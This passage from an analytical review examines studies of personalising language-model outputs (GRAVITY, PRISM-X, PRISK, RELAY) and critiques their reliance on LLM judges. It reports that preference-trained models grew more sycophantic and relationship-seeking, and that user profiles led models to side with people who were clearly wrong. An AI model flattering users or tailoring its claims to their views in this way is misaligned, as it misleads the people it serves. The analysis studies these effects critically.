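The other problem is that the drops are measured from 86.73%, which is exactly the rate at which human participants preferred GRAVITY to the originals in a separate study. GPT-4o's figure for GRAVITY was 82.67%. If the researchers subtracted GPT-4o's later results from the human figure by mistake, every drop is about four points too large, and the effect of the value pairs is 4.9 points instead of 8.9.

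### Results by country and genre

GRAVITY had the highest first-place rate in all four countries, but its lead on preference over the original came from two of them:

| Country | GRAVITY | Best rival | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.75% | LaMP, 79.75% | +1.0 |
| Brazil | 78.5% | PrefAlign, 81.25% | −2.75 |
| Japan | 86.25% | PrefAlign, 74.5% | +11.75 |
| India | 83.75% | UserSFT, 74.5% | +9.25 |

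Dey and colleagues suggest that training on data based on readers' cultural values and personalities produces descriptions that suit them better. That may be right, but stereotyping by GPT-4o could produce the same pattern. GPT-4o had each reader's country both when it labelled their values and when it judged the descriptions. If it associates Japanese readers with duty and harmony, GRAVITY would learn to emphasise these values for them, and GPT-4o would favour those descriptions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) warns that giving a judge demographic details can move its verdicts towards or away from a group's real judgements.

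Later work by Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gives some support to the cultural explanation, though only for groups. They trained separate models to represent the populations of five countries, using written reasons based on psychological and cultural theory. These models scored 8.59% higher on average than the best alternative in tests of personality, values, cultural norms and morality. They also outperformed demographic prompting and models fine-tuned on survey answers.

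GRAVITY worked better for fiction than for non-fiction. GPT-4o preferred GRAVITY's descriptions to the originals more than 75% of the time for fiction and about 65% of the time for non-fiction. Dey and colleagues think that characters and emotional storylines are easier to connect to a reader's values than facts are. The two rates are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 82.7%, because if half of the books were non-fiction, the rate for fiction would have to be about 100%.

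### What 120 people preferred

The 120 people who checked GPT-4o's value labels also named their favourite genres and filled in a short personality questionnaire. Each then ranked three descriptions of ten books, namely the original, TriAgent's version and GRAVITY's:

| Description | Ranked first | Preferred to the original | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.8% | – | 3.48 |
| TriAgent | 30.9% | 78.9% | 4.09 |
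| GRAVITY | 61.3% | 86.7% | 4.15 |

The study's abstract reports that people preferred GRAVITY "over 86% of the time", but this is in comparison with the original descriptions. The first-place rates imply that people preferred GRAVITY to TriAgent between 61% and 69% of the time. This is a range because the original came first in 7.8% of rankings, and either rewrite could have been second in those. The lead is still substantial, and these were real people judging texts written for them. But they rated the two rewrites almost equally for interest, 4.15 and 4.09, so most probably had only a slight preference.

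TriAgent was also a weak comparison, since GPT-4o had ranked it first less often than PrefAlign, UserSFT, LaMP or UserSummary. It usually works from a summary of a person's reviews, but the participants' profiles came from questionnaires, and Dey and colleagues describe TriAgent as a baseline that "does not rely on additional user or synthetic data". It may therefore have had less information about the participants than GRAVITY, which used what they had said about their genres, values and personality. If so, the result reflects that difference as well as any difference between the methods.

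A sample question from the study suggests how much general quality could matter. It includes three descriptions of a novel about a girl who has to tutor her former best friend. One is emotional and full of imagery, another is flat, with sentences such as "Overall, the story tells what happens to Cleo after her friendship ends," and the third reads like a publisher's blurb. The sample doesn't show which system wrote which description, but readers could find the flat one dull whatever their values.

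The participants' explanations are better evidence that values played a part. A Brazilian woman who strongly supported women's rights picked out a passage about a character who takes control of "her own body and destiny", and said feminism had been a passion of hers for years. A Japanese participant who valued culture and religion liked a description that named an Aztec festival, which the other two versions had not highlighted as well. These are selected examples, so they show that personalisation sometimes worked as intended, but not how often.

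### Training, information or a shared judge

PrefAlign's high score is the best clue to why GRAVITY won. DemoBased and PrefAlign use the same prompt to write a description, containing only the reader's age, gender and country. They differ in PrefAlign's training on engaging and dull descriptions:

| | Demographics in the prompt | Values and personality added |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | DemoBased, 68.5% | Not tested |
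| DPO | PrefAlign, 79.0% | GRAVITY, 82.7% |

The percentages are again how often GPT-4o preferred the description to the original. Training raised the rate by 10.5 points without adding any information about the reader to the prompt. GRAVITY's richer profile and different training pairs together added only another 3.7 points. Since GPT-4o was ranking descriptions by how engaging they were, a model trained to write engaging descriptions was bound to do well. Much of DPO's advantage in this experiment may therefore come from better writing for all readers.

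The remaining 3.7 points could have several causes. GRAVITY's prompt included values and personality, and its training pairs were of a different kind and up to ten times as numerous as most readers had in PrefAlign. Testing the cell marked "Not tested" would help separate these causes. If an untrained model with GRAVITY's profile in its prompt also reached 80%, the bookseller could skip the training.

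The judge may also have favoured GRAVITY. GPT-4o labelled the readers' values, wrote the scenes in the training pairs, and then judged the descriptions as those readers, so its mistakes about a person could affect both the training pairs and the judgements. Sawant found the same circularity in judgements of style. However, UserSummary should have benefited even more, because its prompt contained the same kind of GPT-4o summary as the judge's, yet it came first only 9.25% of the time. Circularity may have added to GRAVITY's lead, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

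The order of the texts is a smaller concern. LLM judges tend to favour whatever comes first, so *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) randomised the order. Dey and colleagues' ranking prompt lists the original first, and they don't mention shuffling. A fixed order would have made every method look slightly worse against the original. It could also have changed how the methods ranked against each other, depending on their positions in the list.

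### Details that do not match

The preprint gives GRAVITY's base model as Llama 3.1 8B in one place and Llama 3.2 3B in another. It is also inconsistent about which method GRAVITY was compared with in the human study. It mostly names TriAgent, but names LaMP in the text and a caption discussing the results. LaMP beat TriAgent on all three of GPT-4o's measures, so the human result would be more impressive if the comparison had been with LaMP.

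Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Only one description of a book can come first, but the first-place rates add up to 105% for American readers and 95.5% for Indian readers. PrefAlign's overall interest score is 4.24, although its highest score in any country is 4.08. These errors cast doubt on differences of three or four points, which is about the size of GRAVITY's lead over PrefAlign, but they are too small to overturn the large differences, such as the one between DemoBased and GRAVITY.

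The study appeared in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. The published abstract repeats the main claims, including preference gains "over 4%" higher than the baselines'. GRAVITY's lead over PrefAlign is 3.7 percentage points, or 4.6% of PrefAlign's rate. The abstract still includes a promise to release code and data "upon acceptance". The individual rankings would resolve most of the contradictions.

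### A fairer comparison

To compare prompting with training, a study would have to give every method the same information about the reader. It could put each person's value profile into the prompts of three versions of the same base model: one without further training, one trained with SFT and one trained with DPO. All three would use the same final prompt and write descriptions of the same length. The SFT and DPO models would train on the same number of examples about the same books. Any remaining difference would then come from the training.

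To compare kinds of information, the study would keep the training fixed and vary the information about the reader. One DPO model could receive demographics, another a value profile and another the reader's reviews, each trained on the same number of pairs. The two descriptions in each pair should be equally engaging but differ in emphasis, like the harvest and departure versions.

Neither design shows whether a text suits one reader in particular. To test that, each reader should also see the description that the same system wrote for somebody else, as the judges of Wen and colleagues' rewrites did. The 120 participants could have made this comparison, since GRAVITY could already describe each book for two people with different values.

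When researchers can't ask people every time, they could at least use a judge that doesn't depend on a summary written by the model that produced the training data. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) proposes giving a model examples of a person's past judgements. The model first predicts whether the person would have any preference between two texts, then which one they would choose. Amazon's reviews don't record choices between descriptions, so researchers would have to collect some from each reader. Allowing for no preference would be especially useful when comparing rewrites like GRAVITY's and TriAgent's, which the participants found almost equally interesting.

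## Prompting and fine-tuning judged by the people they were fitted to

In most of the experiments that compared several methods, a language model decided which text a person would like. GRAVITY's 120 participants judged texts written for them, but they compared only one trained system with one prompted system. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *PRISM-X*. They built prompted and trained models from people's earlier choices, then brought the same people back to judge the results.

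### The participants and the four models

The earlier choices come from PRISM. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave and about their own values, then talked to some of the study's 21 language models. Each person typed an opening message, rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they rated highest. This produced 68,371 ratings, about 46 per person. *PEARL* (2026) reports that PRISM is still the only public dataset in which the same person gives numerical ratings to several replies to one prompt and also fills in a survey about their preferences.

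*PEARL* also reports that participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, and treats this as a sign of substantial disagreement. But this spread could arise because some people give higher marks than others. Personalisation is useful only if people would rank the same replies differently, and PRISM can't show this directly because all the participants wrote their own prompts.

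In September 2025, 530 of them returned. They were born in 52 countries, though 42% were born in the United Kingdom or the United States. Each talked to four models:

| Model | What it had about the participant | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Nothing | None |
| Prompted | Demographic details, or these plus the person's own statement of preferences and a GPT-4o summary | None |
| Pooled | Nothing | DPO on all PRISM participants' choices |
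| Personal | A vector learned from their choices in 2023 | P-DPO on all PRISM participants' choices |

The generic, pooled and personal models were all versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompted model had four versions, combining two kinds of prompt with two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), and each participant saw one of them.

Each participant's vector takes up the space of ten tokens. Training the personal model also changed the weights that all participants share, so that model learned from everyone's choices, much as the pooled model did. Comparing the two models therefore gives a fair idea of what the personal vectors add. GRAVITY's experiment had no such control.

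Participants had four sets of conversations: about anything they liked, about something that represented their values, about something controversial, and about their emotional wellbeing. Only the last was new since 2023. The models had anonymous labels and appeared in random positions. Each participant typed one opening message, saw all four replies, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10.

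### What they preferred

| Model | Favourite first reply | Final rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly payment, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

If participants had picked at random, each model would have had 25% of the first choices. The average bid was $2.96 a week. Nobody paid anything, and the researchers explained afterwards that they could not provide subscriptions, so the bids are closer to another rating than to real purchases.

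Both trained models clearly beat the other two, but most of the personal model's lead came from training on everyone's choices. The pooled model had 66% of that lead on first replies, 75% on ratings and 77% on payments. In the final rankings, the personal model beat the generic model in about 59% of direct comparisons and the pooled model in 51% (margin of error 49% to 53%).

The people judged personal vectors much less favourably than GPT-4o did when it played the PRISM participants in the original test of P-DPO. The two tests also differ in other ways, but a developer who had seen only the earlier result would have expected far more from the vectors.

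Even the personal model's small lead over the pooled model is uncertain. Technical errors affected 6.7% of conversations, most often those with the pooled model, and a model that failed on its first reply lost about 56 rating points. The personal model led by 1.5 points after a statistical adjustment for errors, by 4.0 points without it, and by 0.4 points when every participant who met an error was excluded. The advantage of training over no training holds in all three analyses.

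### Did the prompts make the replies worse?

Kirk and colleagues conclude that putting information about the user into the prompt hurt performance in their study, but their appendix suggests that most of the drop came from the larger model. The 8-billion-parameter model scored about 58 with a summary and 57 with demographic details only, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 52 and 51. On the same basis, the generic model, which is the same 8-billion-parameter model without the added prompt, scored roughly 59, so adding the prompt lowered its score by only a point or two.

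Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the prompted versions minimal, but a six-point drop is as large as the personal model's lead over the generic one. They don't explain why the larger model did worse. For this model, prompting with a summary of a person's past choices had no visible benefit over prompting with their age, gender and employment, since the results differed by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

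The personal vector also used only ten tokens per request, compared with 175 for the demographic prompt and 581 for the summary prompt. These figures leave out the computation needed to train the vector, whereas a summary needs no training. The vector also works only with the model it was trained with, while a bookseller could use a summary of Ana's reviews with any model.

### Why the personal part added so little

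One explanation is that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues expected that training on people with contradictory wishes might produce a model that suited nobody very well, but they found no sign of this.

They also point out that a pooled model can personalise without knowing who is typing. People with different preferences tend to ask about different things, so the model can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question, such as one about prayer, usually like. This wouldn't help a bookseller much, because every customer's rewrite starts from the same neutral description of Clara's story, and a model that knows nothing about the reader can't tell Ana from someone who prizes independence. A personal vector could therefore help more with rewriting than it did with conversation, though nobody has tested this.

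Each person's vector was also fitted to little data, about 46 ratings from a handful of conversations, and was a mixture of just ten shared vectors. The two-year gap is a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants who were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave agreed that it still represented their preferences.

The results for each kind of conversation hint that the vectors helped more when people's values were at stake:

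| Conversation | Personal model's lead over the pooled model, in rating points |
|---|---|
| Anything | −0.3 |
| Emotional wellbeing | +1.6 |
| Something that represents the person's values | +1.8 |
| Something controversial | +2.7 |

One would expect this pattern if personalisation matters most where people disagree. However, the differences between the rows could be due to chance, so a larger study would be needed to confirm them.

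Participants were poor at detecting personalisation. After the first replies, they also picked the one that felt most personalised, and in 79% of cases it was their favourite. They found the pooled model, which had no information about them, more personalised than the prompted model, which had their details. If Ana told the bookseller that a description seemed written just for her, it might only mean that she liked it.

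### Longer replies

All four models were told to keep their replies to around 50 words, but their first replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic one and 355 for the two trained ones. Participants preferred longer replies, with each extra 100 characters multiplying the odds that they would pick a reply by 1.57.

That is enough to check how much length could explain. Compared with the generic model, the trained models' extra 49 characters and the prompted model's missing 44 should change the odds by factors of

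$$1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.57^{-0.44} \approx 0.82$$

The real factors were 1.31 for the pooled model, 1.46 for the personal one and 0.80 for the prompted one. Length alone therefore predicts nearly all of the prompted model's penalty and most of the pooled model's advantage. The researchers' own adjustment for length gives a similar picture:

| Compared with the generic model | Pooled | Personal | Prompted |
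|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite first reply | 1.31 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking first at the end | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Rating points | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| The same, adjusted for length | +2.5 | +3.3 | −2.0 |

An odds factor of 1 means the model did as well as the generic model. After the adjustment, the prompted model matched the generic model on both kinds of choice, although its ratings were still two points lower.

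Kirk and colleagues think the personal model's remaining advantage suggests that individual personalisation does more than lengthen replies. The first replies give this some support. But comparing the personal model with the pooled model is what isolates personalisation, and the two have identical adjusted odds in the final rankings. The personal model's lead over the pooled model in ratings falls from 1.5 points to 0.7.

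The adjustment may also remove too much, because a longer reply has room for more useful detail, and giving fuller answers to a person who wants them is part of suiting that person. In the later turns, cause and effect can be reversed, since people may talk for longer to a model they already like. The first replies avoid that problem, because the models wrote them before the conversations diverged.

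It isn't clear why the prompted model wrote less. The only summary the researchers published describes a retired man who likes "informative and concise" replies and rejects wordy ones, so perhaps the summaries led the model to write shorter replies. That can't be the whole reason, because the demographic prompts contained no such advice. A bookseller can avoid the problem by making every version of a description the same length. The harvest and departure versions of Clara's story are already close in length.

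### Flattery and friendliness

Training on people's choices changed more than length. GPT-5.4 rated every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The trained models scored higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement, unearned praise and reluctance to disagree), relationship-seeking (acting as a friend and claiming to share the user's experiences) and specificity (concrete detail suited to the user's situation).

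The researchers also estimated how strongly each trait predicted participants' ratings when the other traits and length stayed the same. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough idea of how much each trait contributed to the trained models' success:

| Trait | Increase in the trained models | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
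| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products add up to 5.9 of the roughly 6.9 points separating the two trained models from the two untrained ones. Willingness to take a position fell slightly and had no effect on ratings. These are correlations, so they can't prove that participants rewarded the traits themselves. Taken at face value, though, flattery and friendliness together account for 1.8 points, more than the personal vectors added.

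If people choose the more agreeable of two replies slightly more often, DPO makes the model more agreeable, whether or not they wanted a flattering model. People then reward the new model for the same trait, and their choices become the next round of training data. The increase in sycophancy was modest here, and the personal model's average score was still only 3.1. But the participants judged short conversations, so their ratings don't measure how they would feel about such a model after months of use.

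This also applies to the pooled model, which learned from the same choices, so it isn't specific to personalisation. But it affects what a bookseller can learn from Ana's choices. If she picks a description that praises people who stay close to their families, she may be responding to the compliment as much as to the book.

### Which methods people accept

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. Averaged over the three questions, the results on a scale of 0 to 100 were approximately:

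| What the AI would learn from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Preferences the person has written down | 76 |
| The person's ratings of its replies | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood and personality | 50 |
| Physical reactions, recorded by a camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the person deliberately supplies the information, and the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. The camera lowers the passive average considerably, so the gap would be smaller for the methods companies are most likely to use. People had also just spent almost an hour rating replies, which may have made rating seem a more natural method.

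Chat history had the most mixed result. Participants rated it nearly as useful as their own written preferences, about six points lower, but about 15 points lower for control. A value profile inferred from a person's writing wasn't on the list. It would probably fall between chat history and psychological characteristics, since it uses the first to estimate something like the second. Showing Ana two descriptions and asking which she prefers is closer to the methods participants liked best.

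### GPT-4o in the participants' place

The researchers then repeated the experiment with simulated participants. GPT-4o received each person's demographic details, statement of preferences and description of their own values. In one version, it read the person's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models on the same kinds of topic before ranking them.

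As a group, the simulated participants estimated the popularity of the four models well, with correlations to the human results of 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. Such high correlations are less impressive with only four models. GPT-4o's ranking of the real conversations also put the pooled model ahead of the personal one, the opposite of the human result in the study's closest comparison.

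Its predictions for individuals were much worse:

| | Named the person's top model | Agreement on pairs of models |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

The study reports the second measure as Kendall's $\tau$. Four models form six pairs, and $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. A $\tau$ of 0.22 corresponds to 61% agreement.

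The last row compares people's ratings with the rankings they gave in the same session. The two picked different favourites almost a third of the time, so no simulator could be expected to reach 100%. But GPT-4o should have easily beaten a guess that everyone's favourite was the personal model, which came first for about 31% of people. With a full profile and its own conversations, GPT-4o was right 32.3% of the time.

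Some of the errors came from the order in which the models were listed in the prompt. When GPT-4o read human conversations, it ranked the first model best 33.8% of the time and the last model best 15.0% of the time. When it held the conversations itself, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Because the researchers shuffled the order, this bias mostly cancelled out across the group, but it could still make the prediction for any one person wrong.

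GPT-4o also rewarded length and sycophancy about as much as people did, which may be one reason it got the group results right. If everyone prefers longer, more sycophantic replies, a judge that favours them too can rank the models correctly without modelling any individual's particular preferences.

The conversations also differed. GPT-4o kept returning to safe subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while people brought up abortion, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the subjects on which values differ most. The simulated participants were far more flattering than the real ones, scoring 3.4 against 1.2, and tended to repeat phrases from their profiles. The models' replies to them were also more sycophantic, specific and opinionated. A test with simulated users can therefore misjudge a model even if those users judge replies as people would, because the model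 behaves differently with them.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer, specially trained simulators may do better. But more detail about the person may not be enough. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) tested preferences between designs and found that detailed personas gave much the same results as generic ones with no features.

Studies that rely on LLM judges are therefore more trustworthy when the differences they report are large. A judge can probably tell that trained models beat untrained ones by a wide margin. It is much less reliable on a gap as small as GRAVITY's 3.7-point lead over PrefAlign, or on whether one text suits Ana better than another. A bookseller could reasonably use simulated readers to weed out dull descriptions, then let customers choose among the rest.

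### Asking other people instead

Researchers who doubt LLM judges often add a small human evaluation, but the evaluators are rarely the people the text was written for. In *COPE* (2026), one person read 204 pairs of responses along with some facts about each simulated user, and preferred the new method in 77% of the pairs where they had a preference. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), three volunteers received a target preference and compared two responses. The method that learned from feedback beat a prompt describing the persona by 56% to 44%, with ties split equally.

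Such checks can show whether a text follows a written description of somebody, but not whether the description is right or whether that person would enjoy the text. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) suggests that judging on a described user's behalf is hard. When human judges did this for answers to ordinary prompts, they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with LLM judges 90% of the time. When the prompts were personalised, agreement fell to 40% between people and 50% between people and LLMs, though the sample was small and the margins of error are very wide. The LLM judges still agreed with each other every time, partly because the researchers had selected examples on which they agreed, so agreement between several models is no substitute for asking the reader.

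PRISM's ratings allow a further check because they come from the people who wrote the prompts. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) compared them with an LLM judge's scores. Participants rated the replies they chose about 28 points above the others, while the judge's scores differed by only about 5. Some of the participants' gap is built into the data, since they continued with whichever reply they had rated highest. Still, the judge barely separated the chosen replies from the rest, so its scores missed most of what mattered to the people choosing.

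### Stronger models and other kinds of text

PRISM-X tested small Llama models from 2024 with unoptimised prompts. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the strongest models, and they limit their result to smaller ones. The replies were also very short, which left little room to use the information in a summary.

The largest recent study with people supports some of this caution about prompting. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a summary, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, of a long survey they had filled in. The second group's had summaries of earlier conversations, and the third group's had no personal information. The first two groups clearly noticed the personalisation, but they didn't find the chatbot more useful, competent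 or appropriate in its responses than the third group did.

People given a personalised chatbot were also less inclined to take its advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may put people off if it seems to know too much too soon. That can't explain the result for the group whose chatbot relied on earlier conversations, because there were none on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the different instructions given to the personalised chatbots may be responsible.

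This study could have missed small benefits. It was designed to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, and in PRISM-X the personal model's lead over the pooled one was only about 0.07. Each person also saw only one kind of chatbot and so couldn't compare kinds. None of the chatbots had personal fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show whether that would have done better.

A newer model may use profiles better. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared responses written with and without a user's profile. Evaluators who could see the profile still preferred the response written without it 54.8% of the time, and those who couldn't see it did so 62.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant that benefited from profiles with all five types of user, and its personalised responses won 57% to 72% of comparisons. This is encouraging for prompting, but it doesn't overturn the results from people judging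 on their own behalf, because these evaluators were not the users themselves.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of persuasion, which is closer to a bookseller's work than a chat about relationships is. In one, on political issues, personalising by prompt, supervised fine-tuning or a personal reward model had only a small effect compared with changes such as using a larger model. In the other, ChatGPT wrote advertisements, political appeals and health messages to match people's psychological profiles, and these were noticeably more persuasive than unpersonalised ones. The second study is closer to fitting a description to Ana's values, but a description that persuades her to buy Clara's story isn't necessarily one she would be glad to have read.

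## Side effects: irrelevant detail, narrower answers and flattery

Information about a reader can also make a text worse. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained GDP to an invented user, a retired police officer. It defined the term correctly, then compared GDP to crime statistics, "given your background as a retired police officer". When another invented user, who had mentioned an inheritance, asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro included condolences for the death of a grandparent in its answer.

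Both examples come from PRISK, a test that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. It measures three side effects:

- **Irrelevant personalisation:** the answer mentions personal details that don't help with the request.
- **Preference narrowing:** the answer leaves out options that this person would find useful.
- **Sycophantic bias:** the answer sides with someone who is clearly in the wrong, or gives up a neutral account for one that suits the person's preferences.

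### Profiles did more damage than retrieved chats

Each of PRISK's roughly 3,000 cases combines a request with a profile and some past chats. The profile lists ten details, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The chats cover a related subject but don't help answer the request. Thirteen models were tested under four conditions: with no personal information, with the profile, with up to three retrieved chats, and with both the profile and chats.

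An LLM judge scored irrelevant personalisation and sycophancy from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores to a scale of 0 to 100 on which higher is better. For narrowing, the score is the percentage of useful options that the answer included. These are the averages across the 13 models:

| Score out of 100 | No information | Retrieved chats | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant detail | 100.0 | 95.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
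| Including useful options | 81.3 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 86.9 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

Wang and colleagues report average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are the percentage-point differences between the first and last columns. The profile alone accounts for most of the degradation on all three measures. Retrieved chats did little harm on the first measure but considerable harm on the second.

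The design of the comparison favours retrieval more than it appears to. The retrieval system first decided whether a request needed any chat history, and a question about GDP usually doesn't, whereas the profile always went into the prompt. Some of retrieval's advantage may therefore come from requests for which the model received no chats. The profiles also included mental health and emotional state, which are more likely to draw comment than Ana's fondness for family customs.

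The first row has a further problem. A model that knows nothing about a person can hardly mention irrelevant facts about them, so its starting score was bound to be close to 100. Scores also varied enormously between models. With a profile in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 for avoiding irrelevant detail but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 10.7, so a bookseller's choice of model could matter more than the choice between a profile and retrieval. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

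### How an answer gets narrower

Wang and colleagues measured narrowing by collecting every option a model suggested across 50 profiles, then marking which ones would be useful to each person.

Suppose Ana asks the bookseller's assistant what kinds of book to try after Clara's story. Across many readers, the model has suggested ten kinds, and six of them would be useful to Ana. Without her profile it lists eight, including five of the useful ones. With her profile it lists four, including three of the useful ones. Its useful-item recall falls from

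$$\frac{5}{6} \approx 83\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{3}{6} = 50\%$$

and its relative coverage, which compares the lengths of the two lists, is $4/8 = 0.5$.

A larger share of the shorter list is useful, three of four suggestions (75%) compared with five of eight (63%), and a customer in a hurry might prefer it. Recall doesn't measure this advantage because it ignores bad suggestions. But the missing items may follow a pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the chance of losing a useful option varied with a person's gender, age and physical health. For Ana, the assistant might drop every novel about someone who breaks with their family, although she has never said she dislikes such novels.

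The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate statistical analysis of 800 results, Wang and colleagues estimate that a profile lowers useful-item recall by only 0.055, or 5.5 points if the scale runs from 0 to 1. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the 37.8-point drop in the main results, though both show a decrease.

### Flattery, and how it differs from fit

Part of the sycophancy test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the posts used, other users had decided that the poster did. Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the poster 67.5% of the time without a profile, and adding a profile raised the rate by 19.5%.

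In another experiment, reversing the preference stated in a profile reversed the position taken in 94.8% of the responses. But when the researchers tried 20 profiles with each of 1,000 requests that had already produced sycophancy, 57.8% of the requests produced it again with at least three-quarters of the profiles. Almost any profile seems to encourage agreement, while the stated preference determines what the model agrees with.

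For questions of perspective, the judge compared each answer with a general one and checked whether it had moved towards the person's preferences. By that standard, the harvest version of Clara's story might count as sycophantic, since it moves towards what Ana values. Wang and colleagues accept that some of the behaviour they measure as a risk may be desirable, depending on the purpose. Six people checked 102 of the results and agreed with the automatic evaluation 84% to 90% of the time. For irrelevant detail and sycophancy, however, they assessed the judge's score and reasons, and seeing these first probably made them more likely to agree.

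Evidence from real chat histories partly supports this result. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then gave personal advice without this history and with it, either as raw conversations or as a summary of the user. The summary raised the rate of overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, in each case more than the raw conversations did. For Llama 4 Scout, the raw conversations raised the rate by 25% and the summary didn't change it significantly. Neither changed the rate significantly for GPT-5.1.

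Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user. So a long prompt can make a model more agreeable even when it contains no information about the reader. A test of Ana's profile should include a control prompt of similar length, because the extra text alone could cause an effect that seems to come from the profile.

PRISK covers only prompting, so it can't show whether an adapter would do less harm. Training also has side effects, including the "personalization tax" on safety and reasoning and the extra flattery from the trained models in PRISM-X.

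### Better understanding, with less reliable facts

A profile's side effects matter more when the text contains medical information. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied plain-language summaries of medical research with 50 American adults who had no medical training. These 50 were the people who completed every stage, out of 128 eligible people invited, and they may have understood health information better than most Americans do.

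Each participant read three summaries by experts. For three other pieces of research, they first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary based on the conversation. The average score on questions about the content was 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries, 13 did worse and ten scored the same. Most of those who did worse lost only one point, but in some cases with larger drops, the conversation had drifted into speculation or away from the main findings.

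The study doesn't show that personalisation caused the improvement. Asking questions gave participants extra time with the subject, and the experts' summaries always came first. A generic summary after the same kind of conversation would have separated these effects from the effect of personalisation.

Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, by 0.17 to 0.45 points out of five. But the ratings were almost unrelated to how much people had understood, so a reader may say that a summary explained something well and still have misunderstood it.

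Chan and colleagues then had five models write summaries for the same people using different information. A profile could be a list of facts or a first-person story containing those facts. The retrieval methods used earlier research summaries and the help that the reader, or similar readers, had wanted with them. These are averages across the five models, with retrieval limited to the reader's single most similar earlier item:

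| Information in the prompt | Reading-level mismatch, in school grades | Requested help provided | Claims supported by the source | Added explanations verified | Summaries with biased framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 27% | 95% | 63% | 0% |
| Profile as a list | 2.9 | 37% | 93% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Profile as a story | 2.7 | 39% | 91% | 54% | 1.6% |
| Retrieved item | 2.9 | 35% | 93% | 54% | 0% |

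Profiles generally suited readers slightly better than retrieval did, but every kind of personalisation made the summaries less reliable. The largest drawback was the fall in verified explanations. The check looked for support in only five passages from medical literature, so the fall doesn't mean that half the explanations were false. A true explanation on an unusual point could fail the check, and personalised summaries may include more explanations of this kind.

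Some summaries introduced or strengthened prejudice about a protected group. This biased framing occurred mainly with the story profiles. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, produced it in 6.5% of its summaries with story profiles, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 never did. Chan and colleagues consider the list the best compromise between fit and safety. But the explanations added with the list were the least often verified, so the choice depends on whether biased framing or unverified explanations matter more.

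### Which values should the system serve?

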